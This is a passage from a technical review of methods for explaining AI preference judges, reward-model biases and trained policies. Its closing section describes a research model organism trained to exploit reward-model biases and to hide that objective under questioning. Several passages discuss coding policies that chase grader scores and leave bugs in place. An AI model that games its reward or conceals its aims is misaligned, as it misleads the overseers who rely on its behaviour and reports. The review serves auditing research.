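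With a tolerance of two percentage points, both constitutions are in the Rashomon set when the judge is the executor, but GPT-4o-mini's constitution is outside it under each of the other executors. With 400 test pairs, chance could explain the smaller gaps but is very unlikely to explain the 12-point gap under the decision tree.

A small decision tree can suggest the wrong rule, even though a tree may appear to be the easiest executor to audit because it spells out how the votes combine. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves (end points) to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 leaves, while a priority vote needs only 2d + 1, or 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority rule, even if a majority vote would describe the labels better.

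In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the combining step without any text to interpret. They told six language models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models had to name a winner if one response was better on some criteria and worse on none, and to answer "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted. The instructions banned majority voting. Every model got all the clear cases right, but the models also named winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Some of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. The 577 that stayed the same all followed the banned majority rule.

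Those six models either had reasoning turned off or lacked it. In another test with reasoning on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Better reasoning helps a model follow a stated rule but can't recover an unstated one. When the instructions left the trade-off open and the models had to read the responses themselves, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

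Pan and colleagues found that models tended to count criteria when they had only the results to go on. If the judges in the constitution study behaved similarly, they probably departed from majority vote more because of their own reading of the responses than because they counted differently.

### One principle, different readings

A model has to interpret each principle before votes can be combined. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply all 60. They also had models repeat the task to measure how often a model's answers matched across runs.

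| Question | Same model, repeated runs | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the principle apply to this pair? | 87.0% agreement | 82.8% agreement |
| If so, which response does it favour? | 80.5% agreement | 72.2% agreement |

The right baseline for the 72% agreement between different models is the agreement between runs of the same model. Two models that understood every principle identically, and were as inconsistent as a single model is between runs, would agree on the favoured response 80.5% of the time. Only the shortfall of about 8 percentage points therefore points to different readings of the principles. The paper calls this "a substantial portion" of the disagreement between models, but it is less than a third of the 28-point total. An auditor who compared 72% with perfect agreement would attribute too much of the disagreement to how the models understand the principles.

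The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, but this doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, and their verdicts still changed, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and test. Small numerical differences in how cloud services process requests are a likely cause, though the study didn't test this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average rate of 13.6% at a temperature of 1. The principle votes seem to have been less stable than most overall verdicts. This may be because a narrow principle often has little bearing on a pair, while the prompt told the model to choose a response unless the principle truly couldn't apply.

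Other evidence suggests that different readings of the same principles are also a problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles rather than to mistakes.

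An entire constitution can also lose accuracy when another model applies it. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in AlpacaEval and took the constitution from GPT-4o that best fit the training pairs. Using it, GPT-4o reproduced 70.0% of the test labels, Claude 3 Haiku 59.7% and Claude 3 Opus 58.9%. Both Claude models were far more accurate with the constitution than without it, so much of its meaning carried over. But the auditor would report a different fit for the same text depending on which model applied it.

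### What ICAI+ improved

Clifford and colleagues also tested a refinement called ICAI+, which changes only how the discoverer produces principles. It tries each candidate on a sample of up to 100 training pairs and drops those with very low coverage or accuracy below 55% (60% in one case). If a candidate's accuracy is less than about ten points above that minimum, the discoverer is given examples where the principle succeeded and failed, and rewrites it. Many rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

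The table compares the two methods on test data. ICAI+ principles applied to about 50% of test pairs on average, up from 17%, and their average accuracy rose from about 60% to 62%. The LightGBM model combines many small decision trees.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
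| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The largest benefit of ICAI+ is that majority voting came within about one percentage point of the judge's accuracy. An auditor can check every vote behind a majority decision. The rewriting seems to have contributed to the gain, because majority votes of ten rewritten principles were more accurate than votes of ten that had only passed the filter.

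The judge improved by only one point and still disagreed with the majority vote on more than a fifth of pairs. ICAI+ also did little to make different models interpret principles the same way. Agreement on the favoured response rose from 72.2% to 73.0%, a change within the margin of error, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The paper attributes much of that fall to GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, which may have handled the longer wording poorly.

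Higher coverage can also make a principle less informative. One ICAI+ principle favours the response with "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This applies to almost any pair, but applying it is close to simply judging which response is better. A model that votes on 30 such principles repeats its overall judgement many times, so the majority vote will resemble its verdict as a judge. Some of the rise in agreement from 73.4% to 78.4% may come from vaguer principles rather than a clearer decision rule.

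### How much low accuracy explains

Accuracies near 65% leave two constitutions plenty of room to contradict each other, and they also make it harder to tell which constitution fits better. With 400 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy of 66% is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, it would be 1.1 points. An auditor working with less accurate constitutions therefore needs a wider tolerance and will end up with a larger Rashomon set.

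But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation. "Lemon" and "citrus" both fit labels that followed exact rules, because the data contained no citrus fruit other than lemons.

Redundant principles are another cause. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 30 principles from the same candidates, the step-by-step search described above and taking the principles with the largest margin of correct over incorrect votes. The judge's average test accuracy was 64.5% with the first method and 64.1% with the second. In an example from AlpacaEval, the two lists shared only three of their first ten principles. The first list included "more specific hashtags" and "character development and progression", while the second included "more descriptive and elaborate" and "detailed justification".

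Several principles on the second list are versions of the same preference for detail, so one can replace another with little effect on the predictions. Cleaner labels would not change this. The step-by-step search avoids such repetition by favouring principles that correct each other's errors. This gives the auditor a more varied list, but no better evidence that it is the right one.

If accuracy is low because the labels are mostly noise, better principles won't help. But GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the original AlpacaEval labels without a constitution and 68.5% with one, so those labels contained some pattern that the constitutions had missed. It would be useful to add random errors to the artificial datasets and count how many more constitutions then fit about equally well, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

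### How much of the fit comes from the judge

The AlpacaEval result also means that an empty constitution would belong to the Rashomon set. GPT-4o's preferences already matched many of the annotators' preferences, so it didn't need principles to predict their choices. Findeis and colleagues recognize this problem and consider accuracy most useful as a test when the labels differ from the judge's own preferences. They also instructed the judge to choose at random if no principle applied, but the accuracy figures don't show how well it complied.

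The judge in the later study had more freedom. Its prompt asked which response was "better overall" based on the principles, with no instruction for pairs that the principles didn't cover. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's own unstated policy, but they report no test without a constitution, so the amount is unknown. This probably happened with GPT-4o-mini's PRISM constitution, since its advice about cashflow and recipe failures can hardly be relevant to most conversations.

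A language-model judge's verdicts may depend on preferences that its written criteria don't capture. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how well a judge's scores on individual criteria account for its overall verdicts. The scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Random inconsistency would also lower these figures, so the unexplained variation can't all be attributed to hidden preferences.

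*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models favored their own answers both with and without a list of grading criteria. Eight models answered 620 medical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it.

A constitution can still have a large effect. GPT-4o matched 26.9% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels without a constitution and 66.4% with one. But reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have matched 72.3%. The constitutions contained principles such as preferring "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few of these may prompt the model to adopt an "opposite persona", even on pairs that no principle covers. If so, the single principle "choose the worse response" might fit the labels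 as well as the whole list.

Swapping constitutions between datasets better tests whether the particular principles matter. Findeis and colleagues did this with two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. On the first group's 30 pairs, GPT-4o matched 77.2% of the labels with that group's constitutions, 58.3% with no constitution and 50.0% with the other group's constitutions. The content of the principles evidently affected how often GPT-4o matched the labels, although the 77.2% comes from the same pairs used to generate the constitutions.

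The group's constitutions mostly favoured concise responses, but the researchers had selected only pairs in which the group preferred a response from one model, Mistral-7b. If Mistral-7b usually wrote shorter answers, a principle favouring concise responses would fit these pairs even if the participants liked something else about its writing.

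## Searching for reward-model biases with language models

An auditor with access to a frozen reward model can test a principle directly, for example by adding a list to a response and measuring how much the score changes. Language models can write many such edits and suggest which properties to edit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, combined these two uses in an automatic search. They define a bias as a consistent preference of the reward model that people would consider undesirable.

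### Edited pairs and bias strength

The search tests attributes, which are descriptions of features that a text either has or lacks, such as "triple spaces between words". A language model called the rewriter makes the smallest change that adds the attribute to a response, with instructions to preserve the length, style and tone. The two versions form an edited pair. If y₁ is the version with attribute A and y₀ the version without it, the bias strength of A is the average difference in reward:

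R(A) = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

The average covers many prompts x. A second language model, the judge, then picks the better version in each pair, and its win rate for the attribute is

J(A) = average of j(x, y₁, y₀)

where j is 1 if the judge prefers y₁, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers y₀. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human opinion.

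This definition covers only disagreements between the reward model and the judge. An attribute that both favour never appears in the results, whether it is a good one, such as accuracy, or a bad one. A list of biases therefore only partly describes what the signal rewards.

The two measures also count pairs differently. If an edit changes the reward by +6 in one pair and by −0.2, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.3 in four others, the bias strength is +1, although the reward model scored the edited version lower in four of the five pairs. Reporting the share of pairs in which the reward rose would show when this happens.

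Edits rarely change exactly one thing, so Wang and colleagues used three rewriters from different companies for their final measurements. For the same response and attribute, the reward changes from any two rewriters correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53. A single edited pair is therefore weak evidence, and averages over hundreds of pairs are more trustworthy. To save money, the researchers also used the original response as y₀ without checking that it lacked the attribute. This was usually safe, but about a third of the originals already had one of the attributes, which probably made that attribute's measured effect too small.

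### Propose, select, mutate, validate

The search handles one topic at a time, using prompts that language models wrote for it:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the differences. The researchers reverse the scores at this step, so that the model looks for faults in answers that actually scored well. They also don't mention reward models, to avoid prompting it for biases that are already well known.
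3. A language model groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group, for a starting set of 64.
4. The program measures R(A) and J(A) on a batch of 16 or 32 prompts. It keeps 16 candidates close to the Pareto frontier, meaning those that few or no others beat on both measures.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the program returns to step 4. There are five rounds in all, and the last keeps ten candidates.
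6. The researchers measure the finalists again on new prompts with all three rewriters. They keep those with statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge, then remove duplicates and harmless attributes by hand.

Each topic involves about 320 attributes. Chance affects several steps, for example by determining which answers the proposer reads and which prompts are in a batch. A small batch can easily rank two similar wordings in the wrong order, and the search may then drop the better one.

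### Results on Skywork-V2-8B

The main target was Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. Wang and colleagues then tested these on prompts not used in the search. They required a significant result from at least two of the three rewriters, and ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of the ten, with ranges across the three rewriters.

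| Attribute | Topic of the prompts | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Brief quotation from a named official, with no citation | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Brief explanations in parentheses | The model's own consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
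| Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | Unethical behaviour | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

Under the usual training formula, a lead of 1.2 points gives a response a 77% chance of being preferred, so these effects are not small. The result in the last row is the least secure, because the judge slightly preferred the versions with the attribute when one of the rewriters made the edits.

Three of the seven failed candidates earned higher rewards, but the judge didn't clearly object to them. One of these was ending with "Hope this helps!". The judge disliked another two, but the reward model didn't reliably give them higher rewards. The remaining two failed both tests.

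The failures also suggest that the search partly adapted to GPT-5-mini, the only rewriter it used. On the test prompts, GPT-5-mini's edits produced the largest reward difference of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with the five or six expected by chance. For long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, the difference was 6.37 with GPT-5-mini and below 1 with the other two. An auditor using only GPT-5-mini would have reported this as a large bias, though the other rewriters barely reproduce it. GPT-5-mini may make heavier edits, or the search may have selected attributes for which its edits had side effects that increased the reward difference.

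### A bias that began with a typo

The triple-space attribute descends from a different hypothesis. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, and the proposer suggested spelling errors as an attribute. Three rounds of variation followed:

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
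| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two attributes, so neither was a bias. The search probably kept them because the judge almost never preferred them, which placed them near the Pareto frontier. Without that typo, the search might never have reached extra spaces.

The effect was easy to reproduce. Wang and colleagues measured it again on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements for each. It was positive for 13 topics, with the highest value, 2.37, for conspiracy theories, and negative for the other seven, with the lowest, −3.68, for workplace emails. The average across the 20 topics is 0.07. An auditor who pooled the topics would conclude that triple spaces have almost no effect on the reward, although they have a strong effect in most topics.

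It isn't obvious how to describe this pattern. The paper observes that the bias appears more often than not when a conversational prompt asks for plain text. This fits the negative results for code and web pages, but short explanations of scientific concepts are also plain text, and their figure was −2.34.

### Quotations or invented detail

When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a brief quotation from an official. In one edited pair, the original answer declined to give information about a newspaper, and the edit added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. An auditor could report that the model rewards quotations, or more broadly that it rewards specific invented details that aren't obviously wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote their own attribute calling for such details. Its bias strength was 2.52, about twice that of the quotation attribute,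 and the judge preferred the edited version only 15.6% of the time.

They conclude that an attribute found by the search may be a special case of a more general bias or merely correlated with it. Both descriptions passed the test, but their predictions differ for an answer with a false date and no quotation.

The examples in the paper suggest a third possibility, that the reward model gives low scores to bare refusals and more points for almost any added sentence. All three original answers printed for the quotation attribute are refusals of one or two sentences, as are all three for the attribute about mistakes that lead to discovery and two of the three for the mental health attribute. A preference for refusals with something after them could therefore explain three of the ten biases. The rewriter had instructions to preserve length, but adding a sentence to "I can't help with that" at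 least doubles it. Adding an accurate and harmless sentence to the same refusals would help separate these explanations.

### Lists on two kinds of prompt

Before the search, the researchers measured some familiar formatting preferences. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, adding a list changed the reward by 0.02 on average, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30 on average. Of the two sets, "the reward model favours lists" is therefore true only of the how-to requests. Bold text raised the average reward on both sets, and emojis lowered it.

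R(A) is an average over prompts, so an explanation that leaves out the prompts is incomplete even if every measurement behind it is correct. The figure of 0.02 could also result from opposite effects that cancel, as they did for triple spaces. An auditor who knew only that figure might expect a policy to gain nothing by writing more lists, and be surprised when the policy starts using more of them in how-to guides.

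### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of the search by planting biases and checking whether the proposer found them. They added a fixed bonus to the reward of any response with a certain attribute, plus random noise to represent everything else that affects the score. The rewarded attributes were section headers, lists, and openings such as "Certainly".

The proposer often named the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The paper's interpretation is that the proposer doesn't rely strictly on what separates high scores from low ones. It seems to suggest features that stand out in the text, whatever the scores. Each proposal is therefore a guess until someone measures it. The planted attributes are also easy for a language model to think of, so the test probably overstates how well the proposer would find an unfamiliar bias.

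Success depended more on how common the attribute was. The proposer did best when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and some didn't, and poorly when nearly all or nearly none did. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. None of the original answers contained triple spaces, so only the variation step could have found them.

The choice of prompts also affects which biases a search finds. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the same Skywork model, for biases named in advance. All five favoured wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers that began with an expression of doubt. None of the 17 candidates concerns such expressions. The two results don't conflict, because those tests used questions with known answers, while the search used mostly conversational topics. But a search that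 finds no bias about expressions of uncertainty is poor evidence that the reward model has none, and estimating how many biases a search has missed takes further work.

### Explaining one comparison at a time

Other methods start from a single pair of responses and try to explain why one scored higher. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses 15 attributes chosen in advance, including helpfulness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them, making the winner worse or the loser better. The edit is called a counterfactual if it flips the reward model's preference and a semifactual if the preference stays the same. The paper then ranks the attributes by importance, based on how often edits to each one flip the preference over many comparisons.

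Preference flips are a coarse measure because they depend on how close the original comparison was. If vagueness always lowers a response's score by one point, making the winning response vaguer flips the preference when that response led by half a point but not when it led by three.

The ranking also depends on which response the auditor edits. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes once by worsening the winning responses and once by improving the losing ones. Across three reward models and three datasets, the rank correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. One model can thus have two quite different lists of the attributes that matter most, for much the same reason that adding and removing a property gave different attributions. The method did well where the researchers had an independent check. On comparisons about harmful requests, the one model trained on such data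 stood out for its sensitivity to harmful content.

A rewriter can change an attribute as broad as "appropriateness" in many ways. On short replies such as "What do you mean?", it often inserted "the hell". The researchers then tested that edit by itself on 110 comparisons, and five reward models preferred the rude version between 15% and 75% of the time. The edits support the claim "prefers rudeness in short questions" better than the much broader claim "insensitive to appropriateness".

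He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, dropped the fixed list and trained a language model to propose its own explanations, which they call mechanisms. A mechanism passes if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers the reward. The explainer first learns from GPT-4o's proposals. A second round of training then teaches it to prefer mechanisms that passed over ones that failed. These are the results for a reward model called FsfairX, with an explainer built on a small Qwen model:

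| Source of the mechanisms | Passed both tests | Predicted the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer before the second round | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer after the second round | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Training clearly helped. As the last two columns show, the final explainer's mechanisms identified the higher-scoring response about 92% of the time, but more than half of them failed at least one edit test. A mechanism can describe a real difference between two responses, and so identify the winner, without being the reason for the higher score.

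Passing isn't strong evidence for an individual mechanism either. An edit that moved the reward up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both about a quarter of the time. Several mechanisms can also pass for the same pair. In one example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the two responses' rewards differ by 6.7 points. Three mechanisms passed, and adding each separately to the lower-scoring response raised its reward by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points. These increases add up to 12.8, nearly twice the gap, so the mechanisms' effects probably overlap. The lower-scoring response claimed that a MacBook has four legs, and more than one of the edits may have corrected that mistake.

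The same problem appears in the method's general findings. From 50 response pairs, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Four are for padding, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, and adding numerical uncertainty. In the paper's illustrations, each of these lengthens the response, so a preference for length might account for all four.

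The researchers also retrained RM-Mistral-7B on pairs in which the worse response had one of the six features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on an equal amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

### Patterns written as code

An auditor can avoid disagreements over how to read an attribute by writing it as a program. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked GPT-4o to propose surface patterns in a dataset, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern such as "more than 300 words" gives the same answer every time, unlike a principle that a language model has to interpret, but such code can't express "invented detail" or "condescending tone".

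The method first tests whether each pattern predicts a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on held-out data. For patterns that pass both tests, language models edit texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers record how the classifier's prediction changes.

These stages gave different results. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. One pattern, which contrasts words such as "always" and "never", multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by ten, but neither model relied on it. A pattern can therefore correctly explain the labels without explaining how a model trained on them behaves.

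Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the statistical stages to the preference data in RewardBench 2, but without testing a reward model. In one part of the data, four features were each more common in rejected responses: more than 300 words, more than 350 words, more than three bullet points and more than five colons. All four passed the statistical tests, and all could reflect a single dislike of long, heavily formatted answers. In another part, the odds of being preferred were 3.6 times as high for responses that named a Harry Potter house. The researchers attribute this to the topics of the questions, which is surely right. Repeating a test on held-out data guards against chance, but the held-out questions come from the same source and can contain the same accidental association.

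### Unstable proposals and stable measurements

The evidence suggests that repeated runs of a search are more likely to measure the same effect for a given attribute than to propose the same attribute. An example from outside reward modelling is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven language models making decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions, and looked for influences that the models didn't mention in their reasoning.

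A language model read 30 inputs from each dataset and proposed concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, the program made one version of an application that emphasized it and one that removed it. The concept's effect is the difference between the two versions' acceptance rates. For example, if emphasizing a concept instead of removing it turns 70 rejections into acceptances and 40 acceptances into rejections among 1,000 applications, the effect is 3 percentage points.

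The hiring results list six gender concepts, some named as favouring men and others as favouring women. The edits changed pronouns or first names, or added a word such as "male" to a job title. All 11 effects reported for these concepts favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, although the models would seem to contradict one another from the concept names alone. Four of the effects were for Claude Sonnet 4, at 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 5.1 points.

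The effect sizes look more alike than they should because the results omit effects too small to be significant. This omission doesn't explain why the effects agree in direction, since a significant effect in favour of men could also have been included. The proposals, however, varied from run to run, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that some concepts came up only in the runs for certain models. The proposer saw only the applications, not the decisions, so these differences must come from the proposal step rather than from the models under study.

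Two runs can return different lists of biases that are both correct. Suppose a reward model has 40 real biases and each run finds ten of them at random. The two lists would share only two or three biases on average. Such lists are compatible but incomplete explanations, and either one would mislead a reader who took it as a full account of the reward model.

None of the studies that searched for explanations of reward models measured this overlap directly. The table shows what each one repeated.

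| Study | What the researchers repeated | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Measurements of the final candidates, with three rewriters | Whether a second search would find the same biases |
| Jiang and colleagues | The random choice of comparisons, five times | Whether new edits of the same comparisons would give the same explanation |
| He and colleagues | Training of the explainer, with three seeds | Whether the three explainers propose the same mechanisms |
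| Ravuru and Srivastava | Training of the classifiers, with three seeds and a fixed list of patterns; discovery, once more with a different language model | Whether discovery is repeatable on preference data |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They compared searches with one, three and five rounds, keeping the number of candidates at 320. The five-round search did best, but they ran each version only once and say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

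Their score for comparing the searches also depends on wording. It adds up the bias strengths of the attributes found and discounts each one by its similarity to the stronger attributes already counted. Two attributes with strengths of 2 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 would score 2 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. The discount stops a search from gaining credit for paraphrases, but it compares wording rather than predictions, like the grouping step in ICAI.

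With the three seeds, 42.9%, 44.5% and 44.1% of RewardExplainer's mechanisms passed both edit tests. The rates could be this similar even if each explainer gave different reasons for the same preference.

UNMASK comes closest to a test of repeated discovery. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and reran the discovery stages on the same 5,000 sentence pairs. A third language model judged that the two top-ten lists shared eight patterns. Both runs found the three shortcuts known from earlier research, which concern word overlap, negation and length. The second list omitted two patterns that depend on comparing the two sentences, which simple word counts can't detect.

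## Explaining what a trained policy pursues

An auditor with a correct explanation of a reward model still doesn't know what a policy trained on that model has learned to pursue. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, regardless of how the policy produces them internally. Suppose developers train a coding assistant with an automated grader that scores each program by running tests on it, and the assistant soon writes programs that nearly always pass. It may be pursuing the intended task of writing programs that work, or whatever the grader scores highly. It may also just follow habits that happened to earn reward, such as checking the input before using it.

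| Situation | Pursues the task | Pursues high scores | Follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem, thorough tests | Working program | Working program | Working program |
| Tests that miss a serious bug | Fixes the bug | May leave the bug | Fixes it if a habit covers it |
| News that the grader now favours short programs | No change | Shorter programs | No change |

If training consists of familiar problems with thorough tests, an auditor can't tell from the assistant's record which of these explanations is right, however long the record is. Behaviour also doesn't fully determine the reward function, but even an auditor who knows the reward exactly may not know what the policy pursues.

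*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a video game. An agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Until someone moved the coin, "collects coins" and "runs right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well.

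### Taxi policies with identical behaviour

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) say that policies show the Rashomon effect only if they learned from the same data and behave identically but differ internally. This condition is stricter than requiring similar scores.

Their test environment simulates a taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. The policy receives ten numbers, including the taxi's position, the fuel level and the passenger's destination, and chooses one of six actions. The researchers computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy those actions, changing only the random seed. The networks never received a reward, but copying meant they all learned from the same data.

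Watching a few trips wouldn't establish that two policies behave identically, because later passengers appear at random in one of four places. Suppose a policy completes trips after pickups at three of the places but runs out of fuel after a pickup at the fourth. It would still complete all five of five separate test trips about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

Gross and colleagues therefore compared induced Markov chains. A policy's induced Markov chain consists of every state it can reach and the probability of each move between them. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

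P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′)

where π(s) is the action the policy chooses in s, and Tr gives the environment's probability of reaching s′ after that action. A program called COOL-MC starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. A model checker, which is software that proves properties of such systems, then calculates the exact probability of completing five jobs.

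The 100 policies formed ten groups, with identical chains within each group. The largest group contained 82 policies, all certain to complete the five jobs. The other 18 policies failed at least some of the time.

For each of the 82 policies, the researchers computed a saliency map, a form of gradient-based attribution, then combined the results over the whole dataset to rank the ten inputs. Fuel ranked second for some policies, while the taxi's horizontal or vertical position ranked second for others. The paper lists only the 21 policies that share a ranking with at least one other, and these have nine different rankings. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 policies has a unique ranking.

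That count overstates how much the explanations differ. All nine printed rankings put a flag called "done" first, and the next three inputs are always fuel and the taxi's two coordinates. The maps also cover states that the policies never reach, because the dataset contains every state in the environment. Some of the differences may therefore reflect what the policies would do in those states, rather than different reasons for the same behaviour.

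### When the taxi has more work to do

The researchers then took five of the policies with identical behaviour and increased the number of jobs. The table gives each policy's exact probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
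| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The longer tasks were possible, because an optimal policy always completes all ten jobs. "Delivers passengers without running out of fuel" perfectly describes all five policies when there are five jobs. With seven jobs, it is still true of policy 2 but false of policies 1 and 3.

Gross and colleagues conclude that the policies' internal differences show up when the environment changes. The policies did diverge, but the experiment doesn't establish that the saliency maps identified the differences that caused the divergence. Two policies with the same ranking are still separate networks and might diverge just as much. The paper doesn't report how such pairs behaved. If policies with similar rankings failed in similar ways, the maps would be useful for predicting failures.

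Combining the policies helped only partly. A majority vote of the five was certain to complete seven jobs but never completed eight. The researchers report 100% success with up to ten jobs for a looser combination that allows any action chosen by at least one of the five. This is a best case, since it requires someone to pick the right action whenever the policies disagree.

Exact checks of this kind are feasible because the full taxi environment has only 72,064 states. A language model with a 128,000-token vocabulary has about 16 billion possible two-token replies. An auditor can report that two policies for such a model behaved alike on the prompts tested, but can't prove that they behave alike on every prompt.

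### A list of biases or a single aim

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it in an "auditing game". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
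2. They trained it on pairs of responses to favour the one that exploited more of the biases relevant to the prompt. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing any example where one of the five applied.
3. They trained it to hide its objective under questioning.

An auditor could explain the result by listing the policy's 46 biases used in the second stage, such as adding chocolate to recipes, recommending films and using needless decimal places. Or the auditor could write that the policy does what it believes reward models favour. In this literature, a policy "believes" something if it has absorbed the information and acts on it. Both explanations make the same predictions for the 46 biases.

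The two explanations differ on the five biases that the researchers held out. The policy had read that reward models favour these behaviours but had never been trained to produce them. The second stage should have made them more common if the policy had learned to do what reward models favour, but not if it had only learned a list of habits. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five trained biases and five held-out ones, with 100 prompts per bias, and the second stage increased both kinds.

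This result wasn't inevitable. A comparison model, trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, exploited the 46 trained biases more often than before but the five others less often. Tests on the trained biases alone would have suggested the same explanation for both models.

A plain list of habits doesn't explain the comparison model's behaviour either, since it predicts no change on the other five biases. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples where one of the five was relevant but the response didn't use it. Imitating those examples would teach the model to avoid these behaviours. Training on pairs would be less affected, because both responses in a pair usually lacked the behaviour.

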